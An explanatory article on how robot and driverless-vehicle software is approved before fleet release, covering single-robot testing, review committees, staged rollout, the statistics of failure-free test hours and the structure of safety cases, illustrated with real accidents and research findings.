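# Approving robot control software before release: single-robot tests, independent committee review and staged release to a fleet

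## What is a staged approval chain for robot software?

A staged approval chain is a series of checks a new version of a robot's software goes through before it is installed on the whole fleet. Developers try the version in simulation and then on one machine, people who did not build it review the results, and the operator installs it on a few robots before installing it on the rest. A mistake can hurt more people at each successive stage, so developers have to provide more evidence each time.

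Robot control software is the code and learned models that turn sensor readings into movement, including the functions that stop the robot safely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in its draft robotics vocabulary as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy, and counts the control system as part of the robot. By that definition, a software update changes the robot itself, even if the hardware stays the same.

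Suppose a company runs 5,000 warehouse robots that carry goods along aisles where people also work. All the robots get their software from one network, and the company has a new release for them. Each robot works 10 hours a day, so the fleet runs 50,000 robot-hours a day. A single test robot on the same shift would need 5,000 days, more than 13 years, to match one day of the fleet's operation. Some real fleets are far larger. Amazon has over one million robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), though many of them work in areas closed to people.

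### How the software moves a machine, and how it hurts people

Most robot control software divides into perception, planning and motion control. Perception estimates where the robot is and what is around it, planning produces a path, and motion control turns the path into commands for wheels or joints. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes this division in a small wheeled inspection robot. One program estimates the robot's motion from laser scans, the software aligns that estimate with the known surroundings, and a navigation program plans the path and follows it. A separate safety function, which the developers verified on its own, stops the robot when it gets close to an obstacle.

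*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the parts of a safety function for a humanoid robot, the G1, in a work area with one open side. A light curtain across the opening or an emergency-stop button signals danger to a fail-safe computer, which evaluates the signal and sends a wireless stop message to the robot. Cutting the power would stop a cart but make a humanoid fall over, so the message triggers a balanced standing halt instead. The program that receives the message runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which has no safety rating, so a reviewer who checked only the fail-safe computer would miss this part of the safety function.

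Learned models, which are neural networks that engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule, complicate this layout. In some robots, one large network turns camera images and spoken instructions directly into movement. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) says such policies are infeasible to verify with current tools because their safety decisions are mixed with the processing of vision and language. It proposes splitting the network into two modules. The first condenses images and instructions into a small summary, and the second combines that summary with simple safety readings, such as laser distances, to produce the action. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) keeps the learned controller of a heavy wheeled robot intact and adds two safety layers. The lower layer switches to a conventional adaptive controller when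 the learned one misses a performance threshold, and the upper layer monitors whichever controller is running.

Robot software can do harm only through the machine it controls, and a warehouse vehicle carrying a full pallet is heavy enough to crush someone. In May 2019, a woman was labelling pallets beside a driverless vehicle when it set down a load of tile where she was working and pinned her between two pallets. Earlier settings had excluded that area, but someone had changed the vehicle's software to mark it as free. A coworker tried the rear emergency stop, but it failed, and the woman was hospitalised with a dislocated and fractured hip. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes the accident in *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, which summarises a US workplace-safety record.

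In a newer case, a bus and a delivery robot collided in Tallinn in October 2026, and several people were hurt. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, had not finished its inquiry but already expected the fixes to be mainly in software, according to *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. Starship has several thousand robots, and a software fix for a fleet is itself a new release that can introduce new faults.

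### The terms that reviewers use

*Verification* checks that a product meets its written requirements, and *validation* checks that it suits the way people will actually use it. A product can pass the first check and fail the second, as a death at a water-bottling plant in December 2015 illustrates. The plant's driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle, then started again as soon as somebody removed it. The manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Strips of torn plastic wrap often set off the alarm, and investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator reached under the raised forks to pull one out without pressing the stop. The sensor field cleared and the forks came down. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2018) bases this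 account on preliminary data. If it is right, the forklift restarted as designed and would have passed a verification test of the restart. Validation might have shown how workers there cleared plastic from under the forks.

A *configuration* is a software version together with the hardware it runs on and the settings it uses. Approval applies to a whole configuration, never to the code alone. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo, the US driverless-taxi company where they work, approves releases. They define a configuration more narrowly, as the hardware and software built into one vehicle platform for one use, such as ride-hailing. The 2019 injury followed a change of configuration. Altering one zone was enough to create a new configuration, even if the vehicle and its brakes were the same as the day before. In the warehouse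 fleet, the new release on robots with an older laser scanner is a different configuration from the same release on robots with a newer one.

The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks that a system is approved for. In driving it is usually called the "operational design domain" and covers things like geography, time of day and type of road. Waymo (2020) explains that judging whether a vehicle is ready to drive in a residential area with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis from judging whether the same vehicle is ready for streets with mixed limits. If the warehouse robots were approved for dry, level, indoor floors, a wet loading ramp would be outside their domain, even if they could handle it well.

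*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, and it never reaches zero. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which draws on several international safety standards, points out that even a driving system that behaves exactly as specified carries some residual risk, because it shares the road with others. A warehouse robot that correctly stops for everyone in its path may still hit a hand thrust in front of it at the last moment. Developers call a system safe when its residual risk is below a level they have set as acceptable. An *acceptance criterion* is a condition of this kind, set before the evaluation. There is less agreement on how to show that a system meets it. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) wrote that driverless-vehicle companies still had no consensus on how to build the case for readiness.

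The standard form for that case is a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the warehouse fleet, one branch of the argument might claim that a loaded robot stops before it touches a person standing in its path. Two smaller claims would support this, each with its own measurements: that the scanner detects a person at three metres and that the robot can brake to a stop in less than two. Writing the argument out makes its assumptions visible. If the engineers measured the braking distance on dry concrete, a reader can ask whether the robot would also stop in time on the wet floor where the roof leaks.

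### The stages in order

Companies do not all test in the same sequence. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine driverless-vehicle companies in six countries. They found that test plans varied with the function being tested and that teams returned to earlier kinds of test as the software changed. Nine interviews are a small sample, and the researchers found seven of the nine people through their own contacts. But the general progression from virtual tests to physical ones and then to public roads fits what Waymo has published, and it also applies to warehouses.

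The chain begins with simulation and bench tests, to find as many faults as possible while nobody can get hurt. A simulator can run thousands of situations, including rare and dangerous ones. Bench tests then connect the real onboard computer to a simulated world, which reveals delays and hardware failures that pure simulation misses. One engineer told Song and colleagues that learned models may behave differently after being compressed to fit the vehicle's computer. The team then sends forward a *release candidate*, one fixed version of the software, with a record of the situations it passed and failed.

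The software is next tested on one physical robot, usually on a closed site, with real sensors, floors and brakes instead of simulated ones. The results also help check the simulator. Waymo, for example, uses closed-course tests to check that its simulated vehicles brake as the real ones do. This stage produces a test report that lists the configuration, the conditions and the result against each acceptance criterion. Testing a single robot gives only weak evidence about rare faults because it runs for so few hours.

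The committee receives the test report and the safety case, and judges whether the evidence covers the intended use and whether the residual risk is acceptable. Test results alone cannot settle these questions. Approval usually comes with conditions. At Waymo, as Favarò and colleagues describe it, the decision also sets which conditions the vehicles may drive in, how many miles the fleet may cover, how those miles are divided among cities and how gradual the rollout is. The warehouse company's board might let the release run on 50 robots at two sites, away from the ramps, until the board has seen two weeks of data.

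These *conditions of approval* accompany the software. An authorised person should also attach a cryptographic signature to the approved file, which each robot's computer checks before installing anything. If even one character of the file has changed since it was signed, the check fails. The signature proves that the robot is getting the version the committee approved, but not that the committee was right to approve it.

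Limited release puts the software into real service on a few machines. Fifty robots are 1% of the example fleet and log 500 robot-hours a day, so at a given hourly accident rate they do a hundredth of the harm that all 5,000 would. The operator compares the results with the predictions from testing and widens the release only if they agree. One company told Song and colleagues that it sets mileage targets for each phase.

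Phased deployments in warehouses can look like this stage but serve a different purpose. *Robust.AI Introduces "Crawl, Walk, Run" Automation Model with ShipLab Deployment* (2026) announced a pilot at a Californian fulfilment company that grows into a full fleet after "successful validation". The customer pays for each phase only after both companies confirm that the robots have met performance targets. This is a sensible way to test whether the robots are worth paying for, but it doesn't show that their risk is acceptable.

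In full release, every robot receives the approved version and uses it for ordinary work. Checking continues as *in-service monitoring*, and the operator can still return the robots to the previous version (*rollback*). In 2020, Waymo had engineers on call around the clock who could restrict all or part of the fleet. Developers turn incident records and driving logs into new simulated situations for testing the next release candidate.

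### Which committee?

People use "committee" for at least five different bodies in this field, and only some of them ever see a particular release.

A company's release board decides whether to release new software. Waymo's release process is the best documented. The owner of each evaluation method writes a report on the candidate software. A steering committee of senior leaders reads the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. In 2020, Waymo described that board as executives from its safety, engineering and product teams. Such a board knows the system well and can act within days, but its members work for the company that wants to release the software.

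A standards committee writes requirements but does not normally approve products. ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, works only on standardisation, and its scope excludes toys and military robots. ISO lists 34 published standards under the committee and 23 in development. Its working groups cover subjects such as industrial safety and legged or balancing robots. Developers do not submit releases to TC 299 for approval, and ISO states that it neither performs certification nor issues certificates. A brochure that calls a robot "ISO-certified" therefore does not identify who certified it.

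An accredited assessor, or certification body, is an outside organisation that checks a product or a company against a published standard. According to ISO, these bodies are largely private and issue certificates under their own names. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies in turn. Checking a product against a standard or a law is called *conformity assessment*, and in some cases the maker may do this itself. An assessor's certificate covers only the configuration and the standard that it names, so a robot can hold a valid certificate for its emergency stop even if nobody outside the company has looked at its path planner.

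A government approval authority, such as an aviation regulator or an agency that approves vehicle types, makes legally binding decisions. A product may not fly or go on sale without the authority's permission. Whether a robot needs this permission depends on the country and the machine.

Panels of senior officials appear mainly in military procurement. For example, the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires high-ranking officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding. Officials at that level consider law and policy as well as engineering, and they rely on others to examine the code beforehand.

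For the 5,000 warehouse robots, the committee that reads the test report is most likely the company's own release board. The board follows requirements that a standards committee wrote, and an accredited assessor may have certified the safety functions of an earlier configuration.

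## What can testing on a single robot show?

Testing on one robot limits the damage a bad release can do. If new software drives a warehouse robot into a rack on a closed site with nobody nearby, only the robot and the rack are damaged. The test also exposes obvious faults, lets engineers check whether the robot behaves as it did in simulation, and produces measurements that reviewers later weigh in the safety case.

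Testing on a single robot can catch frequent faults but is unlikely to catch rare ones. Suppose the release fails to brake in one approach out of 20. The chance that 60 approaches all go well is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so an afternoon of driving the robot at a dummy has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. A fault that appears once in 20,000 approaches would need about 60,000 runs for the same chance of detection, and no test team will do that many with one robot.

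### From the simulator to the road

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written by company researchers, describes in detail how Waymo tests a release before removing the human driver. The tests check whether the release can cope when somebody else does something dangerous, such as running a red light or stepping out from behind a van. Waymo draws these situations from crash databases, recordings of human driving and its own test logs. Most often, drivers act out an encounter on a closed track at safe distances while a car records it with its sensors. Engineers then alter the speeds or positions in a simulator until the encounter calls for an emergency manoeuvre. For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

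The benchmark is a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, whereas all real drivers sometimes look away from the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it had to respond to another road user's mistake. The release met Waymo's acceptance criterion, which requires the software to do at least as well as this model on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must do so within each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, across all vehicle scenarios combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The standard is stricter in the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios because the model reacts faster in them.

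Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, object to using a reference driver because somebody would have to verify that model too, and because requiring a vehicle to beat it in every scenario could lead developers to copy it. They propose fixed rules for some behaviour, so that one collision fails the vehicle if everyone else was behaving reasonably. For other behaviour, a single run gives only a severity score, and pass or fail is decided from many runs together. Waymo's grouping avoids requiring the vehicle to beat the model in every scenario, but verifying the model remains a problem, since Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of theirs rest on expert judgement.

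Waymo's scenarios are also not weighted by how often each situation occurs on the road, so a pass cannot be converted into a crash rate. The programme excludes sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

Engineers call the bench tests that follow simulation *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, because they include the robot's real computer. Waymo does not use these tests in its collision programme because of the cost and time. Instead, the simulator slows each software module to the 95th percentile of its running time in the field, so about one execution in 20 is slower on the road than in the test. In a separate programme, Waymo tests its duplicate brakes and steering on benches and closed courses, with and without faults.

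Engineers could have found the fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, with a bench test they did not run. The rocket's inertial reference units, which measured its motion, reused software from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times faster. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a function that served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5 tried to store a number derived from that speed in a 16-bit integer. The number was too large, and the active unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier, and the rocket swerved and broke up.

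The inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that nobody had tested the rocket's inertial reference units against Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The specification for the units did not include that flight path, and the system-level simulations used software stand-ins instead of the real units. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual flight data, the failure reappeared. The software's good record came from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. A warehouse company makes the same mistake if it tests new software on the slow model of its robot and installs it on the fast one.

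Closed-course tests check how the whole machine works together. Before each driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a track with the same software it is testing in simulation. The cars keep driving even if they hit something, so the targets are soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. These criteria allow the simulator to be too pessimistic but not too optimistic.

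That check is sensible but limited. Seventy scenarios are about half a percent of the library, and a soft dummy cannot stand in for a car crossing at speed, although vehicle conflicts make up the other 52% of the scenarios. Comparing total collisions also lets errors cancel, because a crash that the simulator missed in one scenario can be offset by one that it wrongly predicted in another.

The last tests take place in the real setting, with a person ready to intervene. Waymo starts in a new area with manual driving, moves to automated driving with a trained operator on board, and only then removes the operator. By September 2020 it had driven over 20 million automated miles on public roads, including 74,000 without an operator. When an operator takes over, engineers can simulate what the software would have done next. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 collisions from these simulations in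 which another road user initiated the conflict. A quarter of them, 106, matched nothing in Waymo's large scenario library, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in ways the engineers had not thought of. Waymo then added scenarios for these cases.

Supervised testing, unlike simulation, puts people nearby at risk. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, each time discarding the record of her movement that it needed to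 predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the emergency, it delayed its response by one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control.

Preventing the crash then depended on the operator, who was looking at a phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber had not shown that this human backup worked. A single test vehicle can kill someone, so a supervised test needs its own approval before it begins, including a check of how reliably the operator will stop the robot when necessary.

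### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the test robot works for T hours without a failure. If failures arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time, and the boundary is where

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

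With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If one of the warehouse robots runs for 1,000 hours (100 ten-hour shifts) without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.003 an hour. Across the fleet's 50,000 robot-hours a day, that rate would mean 150 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish between the two. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day across the fleet would take 150,000 failure-free hours on the single robot, or about 41 years of daily shifts. Lowering it to one failure a year would take about 55 million hours, which would take even the full fleet three years. Fifty robots in limited release would match the original 1,000 hours in two days.

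How bad this is depends on what the company counts as a failure. A hundred and fifty unnecessary stops a day would be a nuisance, but that many failures to stop for a person would be intolerable, so the test report should count the two separately.

The formula also rests on assumptions that a robot test easily breaks:

- The failure rate stays constant, so the machine does not wear.
- The test hours resemble the hours in service, with the same floors, loads and people.
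- The configuration does not change during the test. If engineers fix a fault after 600 hours, the new version starts again from zero.
- Somebody notices every failure. A near miss that no sensor records counts as a clean hour.
- The team fixes the length of the test in advance and reports any failure. One failure in 1,000 hours raises the bound from 0.0030 to about 0.0047.

The formula also treats each hour as independent evidence, which is often wrong in robotics. For example, a robot that circles the same aisle for 1,000 hours provides little evidence about how it would perform elsewhere. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials can resemble one another when they share a setup or operator, or when the robot runs continuously. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, each job starts in the state the previous one left, and its developers warn that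 treating such jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. They recommend counting whole runs rather than jobs, or correcting for the dependence.

### The case against proving safety by testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argues that testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is very low. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine running day and night. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of the software and using a vote among the versions to decide the output. The estimated failure rate is far lower if the versions fail independently, but Butler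 and Finelli found that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a failure-free record predicts. If an assessor knows almost nothing about a system beforehand and then watches it run for T hours without failure, the chance that it runs another t hours without failure is roughly T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure on one robot, the assessor should put the chance of another 1,000 without failure at about 50%, and the warehouse fleet runs 1,000 robot-hours in 12 minutes.

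Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same cars. Injuries are more common, so the equivalent test for injuries requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo had driven 20 million miles by 2020, 7% of the 275 million needed for deaths, and had changed its software many times along the way.

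Testing is still useful, because a bad system usually fails early and a failure is more conclusive than a clean run. But test hours should not be the only evidence. Engineers have normally also reviewed the code, analysed the hazards and perhaps watched an earlier version in service for years.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* takes that knowledge into account without overstating it. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to road tests of driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only one statement, such as "we are 90% sure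 that the failure rate is at or below a very low target ε". It then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

Suppose the company must show that the rate is below some larger limit p. In the worst case, the 90% of belief sits exactly at ε, the highest rate that the statement allows and so the one least likely to produce a clean run. The other 10% sits just above p, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of a clean run by luck. After T clean hours, confidence that the rate is below p is at least

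0.9e^(−εT) / (0.9e^(−εT) + 0.1e^(−pT)).

If ε is much smaller than p, this reaches 95% when T is about 0.75/p. The rule of three gives 3/p, so the earlier knowledge cuts the test to a quarter of that length. For the warehouse robot and a limit of 0.003 failures an hour, 250 clean hours would be enough instead of 1,000.

The saving depends heavily on the starting belief. At 50% the test is hardly shorter than before, at 2.9/p. At 95% no test is needed, because the company has already assumed the conclusion. The dispute is then over the 90% figure instead of the test hours. Somebody has to justify that figure with evidence other than the test itself, and the evidence has to apply to this release, on this hardware, in these warehouses. Success in earlier use is not enough, since the Ariane engineers would no doubt have given their reused software a high figure too.

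*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which BMW used to build the safety evidence for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. Werling and colleagues call reliance on road miles alone the "Approval Trap", and measure the car's parts instead of the whole car. In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the complete car would take around 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times the data.

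Werling and colleagues state that their calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose something like heavy spray blinds two sensors together once in 10,000 encounters. The failure rate is then ten times higher than the calculation gives, and there is a 90% chance that this failure won't happen in 1,000 encounters. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to voting software in 1993. In BMW's method, engineers look for such shared causes and model them, which is better than assuming there are none, but it only helps with the causes they think of.

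### Trial counts for learned robots

In robot learning, a *policy* is a learned controller that turns sensor readings into movements. Developers mostly want to know whether a new policy can do the job and whether it does it better than the old one. Policies that handle objects behave slightly differently on each attempt, so developers repeat a task and report a success rate.

Researchers rarely run enough trials on a robot to measure its success rate precisely. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, covers 113 papers on methods, of which 89 report tests on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 do not give the number of trials. Where papers give a count for each task or condition, the most common is ten. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, a success rate around 50%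 is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and by about 10 after 100.

The TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute used a more careful design in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, which compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 in simulation. The operators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They tested every policy from the same starting arrangement, in random order, and matched the objects on the table to a reference image laid over the camera view. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the wider pool of recorded trials and disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.3% of cases.

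The team found that many of the effects it measured would have been undetectable at the usual sample sizes, and warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Even the team's 50 trials per condition are few for judging safety, since a robot that fails about 6% of the time could plausibly complete all 50 without a failure. The trials also did not expose a bug that had scaled some of the training data wrongly, which the team discovered only after finishing them. A smaller follow-up in simulation found that the bug had little effect in familiar conditions and a larger one in unfamiliar conditions.

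The number of trials needed depends mostly on how much the two policies differ in performance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP, which checks the results after every pair of trials and stops once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, an evaluator who finds the results unclear and adds ten more trials raises the chance of a false verdict each time. STEP accounts for this by allotting part of the permitted error to each check.

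| Comparison | Success rates | Permitted false-verdict rate | Trials per side before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early v later training (real robot) | 56% v 92% | 5% | 19–23 |
| Placing a carrot, two settings (real robot) | 59% v 68% | 5% | undecided after 100 |
| Placing a carrot, two policies (real robot) | 68% v 76% | 5% | undecided after 100 |
| Moving an eggplant to a basket, two policies (simulation) | 40% v 56% | 1% | 131 |
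| Stacking a cube, two policies (simulation) | 0% v 3% | 1% | 225 |

The carrot results should worry a release board because 100 trials per policy could not establish a gap of eight or nine percentage points, and new software often differs from the old by only a few. An 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials per policy, according to the standard formula for comparing two success rates.

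Researchers have found some ways to compare policies with fewer trials. One is to start both policies from the same arrangements, as Toyota's team did. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to separate policies 20 points apart, though the figure assumes a rate of disagreement between policies that the literature does not report. Another is to give partial credit. A pass-or-fail score loses the difference between a robot that sets most of the breakfast table but drops a spoon and one that never moves. With graded scores and early stopping, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, needed about 45% fewer hardware trials than a fixed 50 per policy and task. Their guarantee still assumes independent trials under unchanging conditions.

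Simulation can supply some of the missing trials if engineers measure its error. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a small number of real trials, repeat each one in the simulator, and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated results. If the simulator gives 90% success overall but the robot does 10 percentage points worse on the matched cases, the corrected estimate is 80%. The method saved 20–25% of hardware trials, but it saves none when the simulator predicts poorly which cases will fail. Simulators can be very inaccurate, as with a policy cited in the hand survey that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

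Even with these savings, the studies deal with differences of several percentage points in success rates, while safety depends on much rarer events. If a new release doubled the rate of dangerous contact from one task in 10,000 to two, a team would need about 235,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### What one robot cannot reveal

More hours on the same machine would not fix everything, because some faults do not exist on one machine.

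Robots of the same model differ. If technicians mounted the scanner slightly too high on 1% of the fleet, 50 robots have a blind spot near the floor, and a randomly chosen test robot has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The Toyota team used nine robot stations and treated a move to a station that had supplied no training data for the task as a separate test condition. A company with a single test robot can't run that test, but it can at least choose a unit near the edge of the permitted tolerances, rather than the well-kept one in the laboratory, and record its calibration.

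Release schedules are too short for parts to wear much during testing. A hundred shifts will not show what happens when the new software brakes harder than the previous version and the brake pads are three years old. Engineers should fit worn parts to the test robot, but they have to guess which parts matter.

A test site also lacks some of the conditions found elsewhere. When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler to San Francisco, its recordings showed that groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Smaller changes can also affect results. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy for wiping up a spill with familiar objects and then with a checkered towel and a taller mug, and the success rates differed by 52 percentage points. If sites differ a lot, a company may learn more from a few hours at each of ten warehouses than from a long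 run at one. *Physical AI* gives similar advice about choosing test conditions.

Testing a single robot also can't show how robots interact with each other. Two robots can face each other in an aisle and each wait for the other to move, or both swerve to the same side. A site with 100 robots has 4,950 possible pairs, and blockages can involve three or more robots. Simulation can cover some of these interactions if the simulated robots run the real software with realistic delays.

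The network also behaves differently under load. A server answers a single robot's route request at once, but after a power cut 5,000 robots may reconnect and request routes within the same few seconds, and some will be moving on old instructions while they wait. Engineers can simulate this traffic by sending the server thousands of artificial requests, and can delay or cut the test robot's connection to see whether the robot stops safely.

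## What does a review committee examine that testing cannot settle?

A test report records what the robot did in situations that engineers chose. Reviewers have to judge whether the engineers considered the right hazards and whether the tests resemble the work the robot will do. They also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

### Hazards, uses and acceptable risk

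If a hazard is missing from the engineers' list, they will not test for it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian. After stopping, it lost track of the person and dragged them underneath while pulling over. A braking test that ends when the car stops would not expose this fault, however often engineers repeat it. A reviewer might have exposed it by asking what the car does just after a collision.

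A vehicle or robot that stops safely can still create a danger if it stops in the wrong place. A driverless taxi that cannot handle a situation may stop where it is, which avoids a crash but can block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of driverless taxis interfering with its work. A warehouse robot that stops across a fire exit would pass every stopping test even though it blocks the exit.

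Reviewers also compare the tests with the way people work. Test staff who know that a robot is coming tend to stand up straight and face it, but warehouse workers crouch to read labels, walk backwards pulling a trolley and lean out from between racks. A shift supervisor may know these habits better than the engineers do, which is a good reason to include one in the review.

Estimating the size of a risk doesn't establish that people should accept it. ISO 26262, the standard that covers malfunctions in road vehicles, defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". Suppose the evidence suggests that the 5,000 warehouse robots will injure one person a year, and that the forklifts they replace injured three. Some committee members may accept that risk. Others may object that a speed limit would halve the number of injuries at little expense, or that the risk now falls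 entirely on workers on foot.

The total risk from all hazards matters too. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually judge hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. But 100 hazards that each injure someone once in 100 years add up to one injury a year. Harm can also fall mostly on one group, which an average doesn't show. Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports came from in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

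A test engineer can answer for the measured braking distance, but not for the decision to let the robot work beside people. If somebody is hurt, whoever signed the approval will have to explain why the evidence seemed sufficient, so they have a reason to ask difficult questions before signing.

### How a safety case is built

Safety cases developed in response to disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, as Hawkins recounts in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Their structure follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work in the 1950s on how people argue for conclusions they cannot prove. A *claim* is a statement about the system that may be true or false. *Evidence* includes test results, calculations and maintenance records. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. A *defeater* is a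 doubt that, if correct, would invalidate the claim or its support.

The warehouse company's claim that a loaded robot stops before touching a person in its path is too vague to check. The engineers therefore limit it to robots travelling at up to 1.5 metres a second on a dry, level floor. The scanner detects a person at three metres, and the engineers argue that braking starts within 0.3 seconds and that the robot then loses at least 1 metre a second of speed every second. The distance it needs is

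0.3 × 1.5 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.6 metres,

which leaves 1.4 metres to spare.

The calculation assumes that the person stands still. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers almost 2.9 metres in the 1.8 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the two would have to start about 4.5 metres apart to avoid a collision. If they start three metres apart, they meet while the robot is still moving at about 0.7 metres a second. The robot could therefore pass every braking test with a stationary dummy and the claim would still be false. If the company limits the robots to 0.8 metres a second in aisles where people walk, the required distance falls to about 2.3 metres and the claim holds.

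The engineers can set out the whole case in a table, with the doubts beside the evidence:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects a person at three metres | 3,000 approaches without a miss | Everybody in the tests stood upright | Test people who are crouching or partly hidden |
| Braking starts within 0.3 seconds | Timings on the bench | The computer may react more slowly while it loads a new map | Repeat the timings under full load |
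| The robot loses 1 metre a second of speed every second | 200 loaded stops on dry concrete | Brake pads wear, and one roof leaks | Inspect the pads monthly and close wet aisles |
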